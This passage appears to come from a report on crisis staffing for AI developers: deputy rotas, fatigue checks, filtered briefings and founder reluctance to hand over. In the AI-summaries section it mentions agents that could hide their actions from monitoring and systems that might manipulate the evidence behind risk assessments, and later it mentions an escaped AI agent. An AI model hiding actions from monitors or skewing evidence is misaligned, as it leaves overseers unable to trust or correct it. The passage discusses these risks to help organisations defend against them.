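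Shared context takes longer to build. A decision log can preserve the reasoning that handovers tend to lose by recording the reason for each choice, the strongest objection to it and the evidence that would change it. Documents that companies are starting to write for other purposes may also help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become full "safety cases", or structured arguments from evidence about risk. A deputy could use one to find out which assumption a new incident had undermined.

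A deputy practises by making real decisions in ordinary weeks. The chief executive might hand over for one day a month and be unreachable except in an emergency the two have defined beforehand. If the deputy keeps calling, or staff wait for the chief executive to return, the company learns before a crisis that the arrangement does not work. Exercises can then add stress gradually, as described earlier. A capable colleague might need three to six months to become a convincing deputy, although someone who already attends the chief executive's meetings could be ready sooner.

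### Why the pool is small

Secrecy limits who can stand in for a decision-maker. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need stricter separation, especially as the company grew. Anyone outside the smaller group would therefore need further briefing before taking over.

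Even a group of 200 people may have too few suitable deputies to fill the 12-person rota. As a guess, one in ten might have the technical knowledge to judge the model, half of those might have enough standing to give orders to senior colleagues, and four in five of the remainder might be willing and not already essential elsewhere. That leaves 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 people.

Departures make the problem worse. CTech described a wave of executive departures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says its Preparedness team still exists, disputing the report mentioned earlier that it dissolved the team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if a team still formally exists, someone who leaves during a crisis takes away knowledge that colleagues may not have had time to learn.

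A company could have more deputies available by clearing a few more people now, or by keeping former employees under contract. External reviewers would need little briefing, because under Anthropic's policy they may see nearly unredacted reports, but they are less suitable because a reviewer who helped to make a decision could no longer judge it independently. A small government institute has even fewer choices. If only two people there understand a particular biological danger, each is the other's only deputy, and both may be working on the same alarm.

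### Other measures and their costs

Five other measures could help, whatever rota an organisation uses. The table gives rough estimates of their cost and preparation time for a group of six decision-makers.

| Measure | Cost | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fitness check | One or two people on retainer, and a few minutes a day from each leader | One to two months |
| Single filtered briefing | Three editors to cover 16 hours a day | Two to four weeks |
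| AI summaries with human checks | Computing, plus a checker on every shift | One to three months, including tests on past incidents |
| Early discussion of moral limits | Two or three half-day meetings and a yearly review | About a month |
| Family and medical support | A doctor on retainer, security advice and paid childcare | One to two months |

**An outside fitness check.** People who sleep too little over many nights are poor judges of their own decline, and few employees will tell a chief executive to rest. The company could appoint someone whose career does not depend on the chief executive, such as a doctor or a retired crisis official, to check each decision-maker's recent sleep and talk to their colleagues. This person would have the power to order a rest of perhaps ten hours, during which the deputy would take over.

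The main doubt is whether anyone can recognise failing judgment in time. A short reaction test would measure only alertness, which stimulants can restore without restoring judgment. Independent checkers also make mistakes. At National Football League games, doctors not employed by any team help spot concussions. In September 2022 the Miami quarterback Tua Tagovailoa stumbled after a blow, passed the checks and returned to the field. Four days later he went to hospital after another blow. The league and the players' union then agreed to bar any player who showed that kind of unsteadiness from returning to the game.

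A company could adopt a similarly automatic rule that anyone who has slept less than ten hours over two nights hands over their duties, however well they seem. People could lie about their sleep. A director who wanted to remove the chief executive might also try to misuse the checker's power, so the checker should be able to order rest but have no say in who runs the company.

**A single filtered briefing.** An editor can combine messages from all channels into one briefing three times a day. Each briefing would cover what has changed, which decisions are due and what evidence counts against the current plan. In the earlier example, the overloaded executive received nine and a half messages an hour, which caused an average delay of two hours. If an editor handled a third of them, the average delay would fall to about 16 minutes.

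But the editors might leave out an important message. Checking a random sample of what they discard offers limited protection. If they set aside 300 messages and five are important, a second reader who looks at 30 of them has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. It would be safer for the second reader to see every message from the safety and security teams. Any employee should also have a way to send an urgent warning past the editors, though people will use it for trivial matters if nobody objects.

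**AI-written summaries.** An AI system can read thousands of pages of logs while the head of safety sleeps. The Tribune reports that OpenAI already uses AI agents to analyse transcripts and system records as part of its monitoring. In a summary for a decision-maker, each statement should link to the original record, and a person should read the records behind the few statements the decision depends on.

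A summary can mislead without containing an obvious error. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found that AI summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise the results. Newer models may do better, but this kind of mistake would be serious during an incident. "We found no second intrusion in the logs we searched" could become "there was no second intrusion", and a tired executive would have little reason to question it.

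More worryingly, the system under investigation, or a closely related one, could influence the summary. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says assessors should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence when those systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. In October the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

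A model from a different developer would reduce this risk, though the company would then have to send its secrets outside or run the rival's model on its own computers. The organisation also needs to be able to work without AI. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk on climate and AI disasters, Maharaj (2025) argued that people will hesitate to use an off switch unless they have working human backups, because they would lose too much by switching the AI off. She proposed drills, human channels of communication and more diverse decision-makers to guard against groupthink. She did not present tests of these measures, but her point about the off switch applies to a chief executive who cannot follow events without the company's own model and so has a strong reason to leave it running.

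Leaders can **discuss moral limits before an incident**, including which actions they would refuse to take and how they would weigh competing harms. They might agree, for example, never to hide an intrusion from the people it affected. Such an agreement settles at least one argument in advance and gives the person on duty a clear goal, which may reduce decision inertia. The discussion also lets an engineer or deputy find out before a crisis that they could not carry out part of the plan.

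Plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" seem to help people act. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, though the goals were mostly personal ones, such as exercising more. A company's leaders face more pressure to reconsider. In 2024 Anthropic restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But under its current policy, its firm commitments to delay depend partly on what its competitors are doing, though it can still pause in other cases. Leaders may have good reasons to change a limit, but they should have to explain the change to someone who is well rested.

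**Family and medical support.** A leader who is worried about a sick child or a threat to the family home will find it harder to concentrate and sleep. Before a crisis, the company can arrange childcare, a security survey of each leader's home and somewhere for the family to stay. A doctor can also review long-term medication and explain how sleeping pills and stimulants affect the next night's sleep. No trial has shown that these measures improve decisions in a crisis, but decent treatment of people under threat could be reason enough to provide them.

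Confidentiality is the hardest part to arrange. Leaders may hide insomnia or panic attacks from a doctor who can take them off duty. The doctor who treats them should therefore have no role in assessing their fitness for duty, and the company should not see their medical records.

### The case for keeping the same people on duty

People who have handled a crisis from the start know things that nobody has written down, such as which engineer sounded uncertain on the first night, which explanation the team dropped and why, and what the regulator said off the record. Outsiders also trust them personally. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since the Hugging Face incident, and each would probably prefer one familiar caller to a different one every night. A deputy who misunderstands a single commitment may do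 the company more harm than a tired leader would.

The argument for continuity is strongest in the first day. The well-trained artillery teams could still do their job after 38 hours without sleep, and a leader who needs two more hours to finish a negotiation should usually finish it. By the third week, fatigue has begun to damage continuity too, because tired people lose track of tasks nobody reminds them to do and of the results of their earlier choices. The same leader can stay responsible for a problem throughout the crisis and still sleep every night, as long as the deputy handles only urgent matters and leaves the rest for the leader. But no study has compared a tired leader who knows the whole story with a rested deputy who knows most of it, so nobody can say exactly when it becomes better to hand over.

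Rivals will keep working while a company's leaders sleep, and so will an intruder or an escaped AI agent. A careful company that falls behind its rivals may lose its influence over how the technology develops, and less careful companies could then set the pace. Anthropic addresses this concern in its policy. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it still has that lead.

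A good rota is a better response to competitive pressure than sleepless leaders, because a company with deputies keeps working while its chief executive sleeps. Leading companies have also accepted delays much longer than one night. OpenAI paused training for 11 days in the autumn, and Anthropic has postponed its next run by at least six weeks. A company that can wait that long for better safeguards can usually wait eight hours for a rested leader to decide. If an AI agent escaped, early detection and staff with the power to halt it would help more than keeping an exhausted executive awake.

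The competitive argument is stronger against the 12-person rota, which needs nine people beyond the usual three. At 48.6 hours each, they would supply about 437 hours a week that the company could otherwise use for research or repairs. This is a good reason to prefer the six-person or eight-person design unless the nights are very busy.

A founder may refuse to hand over to a temporary deputy. Founders have often succeeded by ignoring advice to slow down, and may believe that nobody else will protect the company's purpose. They might also fear that the deputy would become a permanent replacement, which is understandable after OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman, a co-founder, as chief executive in November 2023. The board may not be able to insist, since some founders control most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

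Decision-makers might agree more readily to hand over power if the transfer is short and reversible. In November 2021 Joe Biden signed a letter that passed the powers of the American presidency to his vice-president, Kamala Harris, while he was under anaesthetic for a routine examination. He took them back 85 minutes later. A founder could sign a similar letter that lets a deputy halt a model between 11pm and 7am, but not restart it, dismiss anyone or sell anything. The founder could sleep during those hours and reverse the deputy's decision in the morning.

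Some founders would still say no, and better evidence about sleep is unlikely to persuade someone who mainly fears losing control. The board could instead add safeguards to the most dangerous decisions. It could require a second signature from someone who has slept, or a wait until the next morning before anyone restarts a model that has escaped. A founder who controls the board could overrule these safeguards too.
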